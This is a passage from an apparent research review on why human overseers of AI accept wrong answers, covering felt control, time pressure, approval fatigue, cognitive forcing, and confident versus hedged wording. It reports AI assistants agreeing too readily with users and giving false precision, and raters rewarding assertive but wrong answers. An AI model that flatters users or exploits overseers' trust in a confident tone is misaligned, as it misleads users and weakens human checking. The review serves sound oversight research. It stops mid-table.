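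### Who minds losing control?

If feeling a lack of control does affect judgement, it probably affects some overseers more than others. Noordewier and Rutjens (2020), in *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*, asked 161 participants at Leiden University to recall an event they could not control and then to argue that the future is unpredictable. Participants with a higher need for structure rated their lack of control as more important and more unpleasant. For each standard deviation increase in need for structure, importance ratings were 0.44 points higher and pleasantness ratings 0.32 points lower, on seven-point scales.

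Two coders who didn't know the hypothesis read the stories and found no sign that people who like order had recalled worse experiences than others. This suggests that the participants differed in how they felt about similar events. Across three studies, need for structure changed how people rated a loss of control but not how they rated having it.

These are ratings of a memory, and Noordewier and Rutjens did not test whether the people who minded most went on to prefer orderly explanations. An AI developer would need that test to know which raters to worry about.

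### Power over other people

Research on low power usually concerns advice from another person, and has produced clearer results. In four studies published in 2011, Kelly See and colleagues found that people with more power took less advice. One study used coworkers' ratings of how readily professionals accepted input from others, and two were experiments that manipulated power. Participants with more power were also more confident in their own judgement, which statistically explained part of the effect. In the last study, their final answers were less accurate.

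In experiments that Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick published in 2012, participants with low or neutral power gave more weight to advice from experts than from novices, so the low-power participants had not become gullible. Participants with high power discounted advice from both groups.

These results suggest that power affects advice-taking more through overconfidence among the powerful than through self-doubt among the powerless. If self-doubt were the main cause, people with low power should have responded differently from those with neutral power, but both groups favoured experts. Tost and colleagues also found that competitiveness helped to explain why powerful people ignored advice. Both teams measured confidence rather than changing it directly, so something else that accompanies power could be responsible.

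The studies suggest that a senior physician may be more likely than a junior one to dismiss a correct suggestion from AI software, a form of underreliance. It is uncertain whether people feel competitive towards a chatbot, as they might towards a colleague. The experimental manipulations may also be unreliable. Researchers often make people feel powerful by asking them to recall a time when they had power, and Hoogeveen and colleagues list effects of this kind among those that other psychologists have contested.

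A junior overseer can also accept an AI answer without believing it. If a manager chose the system and dislikes delays, approving its output may be the safer choice for the overseer. Studies that record only the final decision would count this as trust in the AI.

### Felt power among people using algorithms

One recent experiment measured how powerful people felt when they thought an algorithm was choosing posts for them. *Resistance or compliance?* (2025) analysed data from 68 university students who browsed short posts about daily life, films and television. The experimenters told one group that an algorithm had picked the posts to suit their habits and the other that the posts were random, though both groups saw random posts. Students browsed partly with no aim and partly to find a film for a class meeting.

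Students who believed in the algorithm scored higher on a scale of "compliance". They also reported feeling more powerful, agreeing more with statements such as "I can get others to listen to me", though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). When students were looking for a film, feeling more powerful accounted for an estimated 18% of the algorithm's effect on compliance.

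This result isn't comparable to the advice studies, in which power made people less receptive, though it seems to show the reverse. "Compliance" here meant agreeing with statements such as "I like the browsing materials presented" and "I want to see more materials", and nobody had to decide whether anything was true. Some of the reported figures also conflict. The algorithm group's average compliance is given as 5.36, which can't be right if the same students averaged 5.83 with an aim and 5.44 without one. At most, the experiment suggests that people may enjoy material more, and perhaps feel more powerful, when they think an algorithm chose it for them.

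*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from a single week in December 2025. About 60% were with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate conversations for signs that the user might come away with false beliefs or leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

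Sharma and colleagues call these outcomes "disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate or their judgements and actions depart from their own values. The term does not refer to a feeling, so a disempowered person, such as someone who leaves a conversation convinced of a conspiracy theory, may feel more powerful than before.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of conversations about software development. False beliefs mostly arose when the AI agreed too readily with what the user already thought. The next most common cause was false precision, where the AI gave specific answers to questions nobody could answer with certainty.

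The study contains some evidence about people who feel helpless. Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation for vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, for dependence on the AI, and for *authority projection*, in which users place the AI's judgement above their own. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. When any of these factors was more severe, the conversation more often carried a risk of disempowerment, and the user more often appeared to have acted on a false belief or sent a message they regretted. One summary of highly dependent users includes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone", which is close to what compensatory control theory would predict.

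Part of this association comes from how the ratings were made. The same model rated both authority projection and handing over decisions from the same transcript, and telling the AI "you know better than me" is a sign of the first and probably also of the second. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

The higher rates in personal conversations could also arise because people ask questions there whose answers are hard to check. Distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. A user who asks whether her boyfriend loves her may be in distress, but she would have trouble verifying the answer even if she were calm, while a developer who asks about code can run it. The transcripts aren't enough to separate this explanation from the effect of feeling powerless.

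In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret. Users can only mark an answer down for misleading them if they notice that it did. Because users chose which conversations to rate and didn't rate a more careful version of the same reply for comparison, the figures don't prove that people prefer to defer to AI.

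### The missing experiment

No study seems to have lowered people's sense of control and then measured how they evaluate AI answers. Such a study would need a reliable way to lower felt control, and the memory task is a poor candidate. Random feedback might work better, and it resembles what paid raters face when a system accepts or rejects their work for no reason they can see. Researchers should check that the method works on a separate group of participants, because judging answers might itself restore the feeling of control.

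Participants would then judge answers from a current AI model, some right and some wrong. Each answer would come in two versions with the same content, one definite and neatly organised, the other hedged and loosely organised. Half of the participants would have a reliable source to consult. Everyone would give their own answer before seeing the AI's, to isolate the AI's influence.

The sample would have to be large. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that they needed 185 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding strong evidence for an effect of the corrected size. Four such groups would require 740 people, and showing that low control matters only when people cannot check would require more.

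If compensatory control theory is right, people with lowered control should accept more wrong answers in the tidy version than in the loose one, and the difference should be largest among those with a high need for structure. If the inability to check answers matters instead, people with and without lowered control should perform about equally, and both should do better when they have a source to consult. To test low power, some participants would record their confidence in private and then submit their verdicts to a supervisor who favours the AI. If they approve answers they privately doubt, the supervisor has changed what they are willing to say, but their judgement may be as good as anyone's.

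## What does time pressure do to an overseer's checking?

Overseers who can check an AI answer still have to decide whether checking is worth the time. Time is scarcer under a deadline, so we would expect them to check less and accept more errors. In experiments, people under time pressure work faster and often rely more on AI, but the evidence on whether they also accept more wrong answers is mixed.

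### The choice to check

Suppose a developer can check an AI-written function in 4 minutes, and her check catches 80% of errors. A missed error costs her 50 minutes of repairs later. If she believes that 10% of such functions are wrong, checking saves her an average of

10% × 80% × 50 = 4 minutes,

which is exactly what it costs. If the AI's confident tone lowers her belief to 3%, checking saves only 1.2 minutes, so she skips it.

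She decides whether to check based on what she believes the error rate is, but the time she loses by skipping depends on the true rate. If 10% of the functions are wrong, she loses nothing on average by skipping. If 20% are wrong, each check would take 4 minutes and save 8 on average, so she loses 4 minutes for every check she skips.

Now suppose she has a release this afternoon, and a minute before the deadline is worth two minutes tomorrow. More generally, checking pays when

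believed error rate > (value of a minute × minutes per check) / (share of errors caught × cost of a missed error).

When a release deadline makes each minute twice as valuable, the error rate that justifies a full check rises from 10% to 20%. A developer who believes that 15% of the functions are wrong would check them on a quiet day but not before the release. She might skim them instead. If a one-minute skim catches 40% of errors, it is worthwhile above an error rate of 5% on a quiet day and 10% before the release. A deadline may therefore lead people to check less thoroughly before it leads them to stop checking.

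This arithmetic shows that skipping a check can be sensible, so an experiment has to measure the time people save as well as the errors they accept. Few people actually do the arithmetic, and deadlines also make a quick answer attractive by raising the need for closure. It also matters who bears the consequences of a missed error. A paid rater with a quota may lose nothing by missing one, even though the rater's verdict helps to train a model.

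### Following the AI to save time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, presented by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues in March 2024, measured both accuracy and time. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle gave a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and the best medicine addressed the most symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

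In the larger of two experiments, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out. Some saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first. Choosing the best medicine earned 1 point, and choosing an acceptable one earned 0.5.

| Type of help | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Poor advice followed, no timer → timer |
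|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI's recommendation first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

People who saw the recommendation first followed more poor advice when they had a timer (p = 0.008). The last column overstates overreliance as defined here, because it includes acceptable medicines and cases where the person would have chosen the same medicine anyway.

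Their scores barely fell, however. The timer lowered the scores of people working alone far more, so the benefit of the AI grew from 0.11 to 0.23 points per puzzle. At the faster pace, people could also do roughly 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16. Following the AI more often was worthwhile in a game where a wrong medicine loses only the points for that puzzle. It might not be in an emergency department, where a wrong medicine can do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

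The timer had no reliable effect on overreliance in the other experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without it. Those who saw the recommendation first followed poor advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without (p = 0.13). Participants who had already worked with the timer stayed fast in blocks without it, which may have hidden a difference. If the same happens at work, overseers may keep working fast after a busy week ends.

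In the larger experiment, people who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. Personality questionnaires, including one on need for cognition, did not reliably predict who would do this. Swaroop and colleagues report correlations that are inconsistent with their p-values, so it is hard to say how strong any link might be.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

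The alien puzzles had rules that gave the right answer. Pathologists often have to estimate by eye. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Participants estimated alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from an image-recognition model. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The team had studied confirmation bias among pathologists in 2025, and this time looked at how far the AI's figure moved people's own estimates. They calculated

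reliance = |aided − unaided| / (|aided − AI| + |aided − unaided|).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and then answers 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

The AI may not account for all of this difference. Nobody made the second estimate without AI help, so the measure also includes the ordinary inconsistency between two guesses made two weeks apart. Even a move away from the AI's figure, from 20% to 10%, would count as a reliance of 0.25. Hurried guesses are probably less consistent, which could raise the average even if the AI had no more influence.

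Rosbach and colleagues also found that wrong AI predictions turned right answers into wrong ones equally often with and without a countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) each. They counted a case as automation bias if the participant's estimate was on the correct side of a threshold without the AI and moved to the wrong side after a wrong prediction. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum a tissue sample needs for one kind of DNA test. The 280 assessments include images on which the AI was right, so wrong predictions misled participants more than 7% of the time.

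In these cases, participants' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but not more frequent. Each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI reduced participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Experience mattered about as much as the countdown, since reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-level scale of years in the field.

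### Cognitive surrender

Neither of these experiments used a chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three that did, and calls adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

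Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. It gave a short rationale with each answer.

The first experiment had 359 participants and no time limit. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave assigned access at random, so we can attribute the loss of about 14 percentage points to the faulty chatbot.

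People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. Some presumably asked because they were stuck and would have got the question wrong anyway. The figure also doesn't measure how closely they scrutinised the answer, because a person can think hard about a tempting answer and still be convinced. The experiments did not directly observe the state of mind that "surrender" describes.

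Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although they answered only about 51% of questions correctly with it. Their confidence therefore exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 19.5 points for people working alone.

This experiment, like that of Nahar and colleagues, tested need for closure in chatbot users. People with a higher need for closure were no more likely to consult the chatbot and no less accurate, but when they did consult it, they adopted its answers more often (p = 0.036). Shaw and Nave tested several traits against several outcomes, so a result this close to the usual cut-off is weak evidence.

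In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one question, and about half had a limit of 30 seconds per question. On the question without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. But the limit did not make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often. People consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions with the limit and 53.9% without it. After consulting it, they followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. They followed correct answers less often with the limit (67.4% compared with 80.3%), although the limit's effect on following correct answers was not significantly different from its effect on following wrong ones (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if time ran out, and typing a question to a chatbot takes time, so some people may have run out of time before they could enter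 its answer.

A pooled analysis of all three experiments suggests that the time limit also hurt people's ability to correct the chatbot's wrong answers more than their ability to reject them. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected its answer but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. If this holds elsewhere, a deadline should do less harm to an overseer who only has to reject a bad answer than to one who also has to supply a better one.

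### Money and feedback

The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers after consulting it, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning as well as more sceptical.

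When people decide whether to check, money raises the cost of a missed error, while feedback teaches them how often the chatbot is wrong. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so it's unclear which helped. Most overseers would find feedback harder to get than money, because only someone who already knows the right answer can provide it.

Even with both, people answered only 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. None of these experiments combined a time limit with a reward, so they don't show whether incentives would protect an overseer who is in a hurry.

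The chatbot's high error rate also limits how far the results apply to everyday use. Shaw and Nave made it answer incorrectly about half the time on questions that current AI systems usually get right. A participant who expected it to be right 97% of the time would have seen little reason to check, and that expectation might have been reasonable for an ordinary chatbot.

### When the time runs out

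Earlier research on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. The timing of the pressure may partly explain the difference. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could reconsider. Giving people less time before their first answer had no consistent effect on their reliance on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

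These results would make sense if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they already have. A deadline could then cause overreliance when the AI's answer comes first and underreliance when the person's own answer does. This is an inference from several different tasks, and testing it would require an experiment that varies the order and the time limit together.

In longer tasks, hurried people may rely on AI in ways that a count of accepted answers misses. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded 40 freelance developers building small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers used a language model to estimate from the recordings how many steps each project would have taken without AI, then calculated the share of steps the AI saved. A developer who took 6 steps instead of an estimated 10 would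 score 0.4.

The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The one-hour group reused AI outputs more directly and went back and forth with the tool less. The groups did not clearly differ on other measures. AI-written code made up 15.2% of the final code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group (p = 0.07), and both groups reported almost the same mental effort.

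Padmakumar and colleagues ran the study to validate their reliance score. They assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance and took the higher score under time pressure as a sign that the measure works. If the scores had been equal, they would have had reason to doubt the measure before doubting the assumption, so the result is weaker evidence about time pressure than it would seem from the p-value. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean overreliance. People with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well, but some used the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks and understood the result well.

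### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents may stop checking even without a deadline, because approval fatigue sets in after enough harmless requests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is made worse because the person approving the agent's actions usually also wants the task finished, so every careful reading delays their own work.

Suppose that reading a request takes 10 seconds and catches half of the harmful ones. One request in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful action takes two hours (7,200 seconds) to undo. Reading then saves an average of

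0.001 × 0.5 × 7,200 = 3.6 seconds,

so it doesn't seem worth the trouble. But after 200 unread requests, there is an 18% chance that at least one was harmful. And if a particular action could take 20 hours to undo, reading the request saves 36 seconds on average and is clearly worth 10. The user needs to notice which requests are of this kind, and that is difficult when they all look alike.

Repetition can affect whether a check seems worth the time. Every uneventful approval makes harm seem less likely, and a tired reader catches fewer of the harmful actions that do occur. Checking may also take longer as the agent does more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the *irony of automation* in 1983. As a system does more, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. A developer who has approved an agent's changes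 all morning may need several minutes to work out what one command will do in the afternoon. Some developers use quicker checks instead, such as trusting the agent's stated plan or assuming that code that passes its tests is correct.

The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a position and don't report an experiment. Surveys such as that of Salerno and colleagues don't show whether attention declines over a session, and neither would a high approval rate, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would be to plant harmful requests early and late in a long session and compare how many of each people catch.

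To keep overseers attentive, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agent developers interrupt users at strategic points and help them regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They also want organisations that use agents to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them chances to practise their own skills.

### Making people think first

The best-known way to slow people down is cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *forcing functions* with 199 online participants. One made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. The last showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

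Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. In the comparison groups, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the comparison groups. Forcing functions raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but 49% of people with no AI found it. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, forcing functions did not significantly reduce overreliance.

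Forcing functions also did not improve overall performance. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing function and 56% without. Given how often the AI was right, these averages imply that people with a forcing function did roughly 5 percentage points worse when the AI's suggestion was correct. Some of the reduction in overreliance therefore seems to have come with more underreliance.

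Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex. They also said they trusted these systems slightly less and would be slightly less keen to use them. These last two differences were not statistically significant in the whole sample, but they were among people with a high need for cognition.

Forcing functions seemed to benefit people with a high need for cognition most. When the AI was wrong, the functions reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in this group and from 50% to 37% in people with a low need for cognition, but only the first reduction was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that the method could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. However, they report no direct test of whether the reductions differed, and both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, with gains of 21 and 17 points respectively.

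Swaroop and colleagues later tested the answer-first method under time pressure. In their larger experiment, the method made no significant difference without a timer. With a timer, people who answered first followed poor advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw the AI's recommendation at once (p = 0.04). But the answer-first group took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and the two groups' scores were about the same. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research suggesting that experts who have put effort into their own answer may pay less attention to good advice.

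A forcing function also delays the overseer on every correct answer. A 30-second wait on each of 100 answers adds 50 minutes. If 10 of the answers are wrong, and the wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points as in the meal experiment, the overseer accepts 1.6 fewer errors. If each accepted error wastes 50 minutes, that saves 80 minutes. If only 3 answers are wrong, it saves 24 minutes, less than the 50 spent waiting. Before a deadline that doubles the value of a minute, the wait is equivalent to 100 minutes and isn't worthwhile even with 10 wrong answers.

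Both teams therefore suggest using forcing functions selectively. Swaroop and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of a group who saw a mix of formats under time pressure. People prone to overreliance scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and 55% when they saw the recommendation first. On easy puzzles, answering first slowed them down without improving their scores. To apply this at work, a developer would need to know in advance which questions are hard and which users rely on the AI too much. The AI's own uncertainty could help identify the hard questions, and a few test questions with known answers could help identify the overreliant users.

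## Do overseers take confidence for correctness?

A developer who skips a check because an AI system sounds sure is using the *confidence heuristic*, treating a speaker's expressed confidence as evidence that the speaker is right. People routinely use this shortcut with each other, and it often works. Experiments find that confident wording makes people believe an AI's answer more and report fewer errors in it. Hedging can make people more careful, but it helps them tell good answers from bad ones only if the hedges appear mainly on the wrong answers.

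### When a confident tone is informative

Suppose a housing adviser answers 75% of tenants' questions correctly. She sounds sure in 80% of the cases where she is right and in 20% of those where she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sure-sounding answer is right are

(75 / 25) × (80 / 20) = 12 to 1,

or about 92%. The tenant has good reason to believe her more when she sounds sure.

Now suppose a chatbot is also right 75% of the time but sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The odds that a sure-sounding answer is right are (75 / 25) × (95 / 95) = 3 to 1, which is still 75%. A tenant who interprets the chatbot's tone as she would the adviser's will be 92% confident in the answer, 17 points too high.

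The adviser's tone is informative because she has some idea of when she might be wrong and because confident mistakes hurt her. If sounding sure gains her one unit of influence and a confident mistake loses her five, she benefits from sounding sure only when her chance of being wrong is below one in five. If she loses nothing for mistakes, she always benefits from sounding sure.

Even among people, confident wording doesn't always come from the person who knows. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error" when they didn't know what the error was. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were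 about twice as common in answers as in questions. These counts don't show whether the hedged answers were less accurate, but they suggest that readers who discount every hedged statement would often discount the person who is helping.

### When a confident adviser is wrong

In experiments published in 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people stock forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers, along with what happened to each stock. One adviser gave moderate probabilities, and the other gave more extreme ones than his record justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

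Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that a preference for confidence can reverse. Mock jurors considered a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until they learned that both had made a mistake. They then put more trust in the witness who had been unsure about the detail she got wrong. A witness's mistake is easier to recognise than a poor forecast, since a stock with a 90% chance of rising may still fall. That may explain why Price and Stone's participants did not punish overconfidence even though they could see the outcomes.

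Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun reported in 2013 that people gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers they could see were inaccurate. But when information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in paying to see the adviser's record. A confident tone from an AI system could likewise make overseers less inclined to look for its errors.

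People may also attribute confidence to AI systems that have expressed none. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that people judged artificial agents to be more confident than humans who behaved the same way. If this extends to chatbots, a neutral answer may seem more confident coming from a chatbot than from a person.

### Raters and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive AI answers were and compared the errors that raters reported with those the researchers found themselves. Five models (Command 6B and 52B, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and Llama 2 13B) summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions varied how complex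 the language was, and a baseline had no added instruction about style.

Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers did the same for a sample of 300 answers. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
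|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. The researchers found about 11 times as many errors as the crowdworkers in the assertive answers, but less than twice as many in the cautious ones.

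The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements are an imperfect standard. With only about 60 answers per version, the rise in true errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The crowdworkers' instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the typical pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they spent less than three minutes on a pair, which left little time to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Haste can explain why they missed so many errors, but not why they reported fewer in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

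A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, although better answers might simply sound more assertive. Answers from models told to be cautious received the lowest ratings, but those models had refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% when given no instruction. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated that a refusal lowered the overall score more than any other kind of error, and much more than a factual error. A developer who collects only an overall score may therefore learn more about whether an answer was forthcoming than whether it was true.

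### How much wording and length change belief

Hosking and colleagues studied raters looking for errors, while Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely an answer was to be correct. After finding that readers of ordinary AI explanations did this poorly, Steyvers and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 179 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. Each explanation described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, regardless of the model's internal confidence value.

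People believed the "sure" answers most and the "not sure" ones least. For all three models, the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording affected their belief as if it did not. People need not be gullible to respond this way, since the wording was all they had been told about the model's confidence.

The explanations at each level of confidence also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and a version with no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", had about 9. The longer the explanation, the more people believed the answer, though explanations may also persuade for reasons other than length. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

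When Steyvers and colleagues told a model to explain why it was unsure, it sometimes gave worse reasons, so explanations at different confidence levels differed in more than their wording. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but one of its "not sure" explanations recommended a different answer. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure. The results were similar.

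### Preferring an answer known to be false

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to mistake a confident answer for a correct one. People may also prefer a confident answer when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ran four experiments in which a total of 300 people chose between two ChatGPT responses to each of five questions.

In the first experiment, 74 people compared an ordinary response with a version in which true statements were bold and underlined and false ones were grey and crossed out. They chose the ordinary response 223 times out of 370, or 60% (the abstract gives 61%). In another, 71 people compared a response admitting that ChatGPT might not know about a recent event with one that gave false information about it. The instructions explained which kind of response was which. People chose the false response 247 times out of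 355, or 70% (the abstract gives 69%).

In the other two experiments, participants faced the same choices but then had to judge whether a sentence in the response they chose was true, with a 30-second delay if they got it wrong. The share choosing the unmarked version fell to 51%, while the share choosing the confident falsehood hardly changed, at 68%.

These results don't show that most people want falsehoods. Participants described the unmarked version as neater, and a response covered in bold and crossed-out text is unpleasant to read. They also said that accuracy mattered more to them than confidence, and that admitting ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare the gap between these statements and the participants' choices to intending to eat healthily but choosing junk food. Many participants may also have rushed. Of those who had chosen the marked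 version and then had to classify a sentence, 26% got it wrong, although the formatting gave them the answer. The statistical tests also treated each person's five choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results.

The result for admissions of ignorance is easier to believe because Nahar and colleagues also found low satisfaction with refusals. Raters who dislike such answers might mark them down even if they never mistook confidence for correctness, and teaching them to distrust a confident tone would not solve that problem.

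### Do hedges make people more careful?

If people believe confident wording, a developer could make an AI system express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people in September 2023. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given that July, half of which were wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

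| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people agree less with the AI and raised their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

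Accuracy rose even though the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were right about equally often when the AI hedged (75.7%) and when it did not (73.6%), so the hedges seem to have worked as a general warning about the system. People also reported doing their own internet search more often for hedged answers (34.1% compared with 23.0%).

A general warning was useful here because the AI was wrong half the time. People with no AI did better than those who saw its answers without hedges, so almost anything that made people ignore it would have helped. Most systems that people use are right more often than that, so the same warning would do more harm by leading people to ignore more correct answers.

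With the impersonal hedges, people agreed with fewer answers (70.9%, compared with 84.7% without hedges), but their accuracy was almost the same (70.3% and 69.4%). If hedges placed at random made people reject an extra 14% of both right and wrong answers, the effect would depend on how many answers were wrong. If 50 of 100 answers were wrong, people would avoid 7 errors and lose 7 correct answers. If only 5 were wrong, they would avoid fewer than 1 error and lose about 13 correct answers.

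Developers may also be reluctant to add first-person hedges, which worked best, because people who saw them were less inclined to use the system again. One participant said they couldn't trust the system because it was "very non-committal". Less trust may be appropriate when half of a system's answers are wrong, but customers could still switch to a competitor's system that never hedges.

### Hedges that track errors

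Hedges are more useful when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 75 right, and hedges 24 of its answers. The table compares hedges that track errors with hedges spread evenly over all answers.

| | Wrong answers hedged | Correct answers hedged | Hedged answers that are correct | Unhedged answers that are correct |
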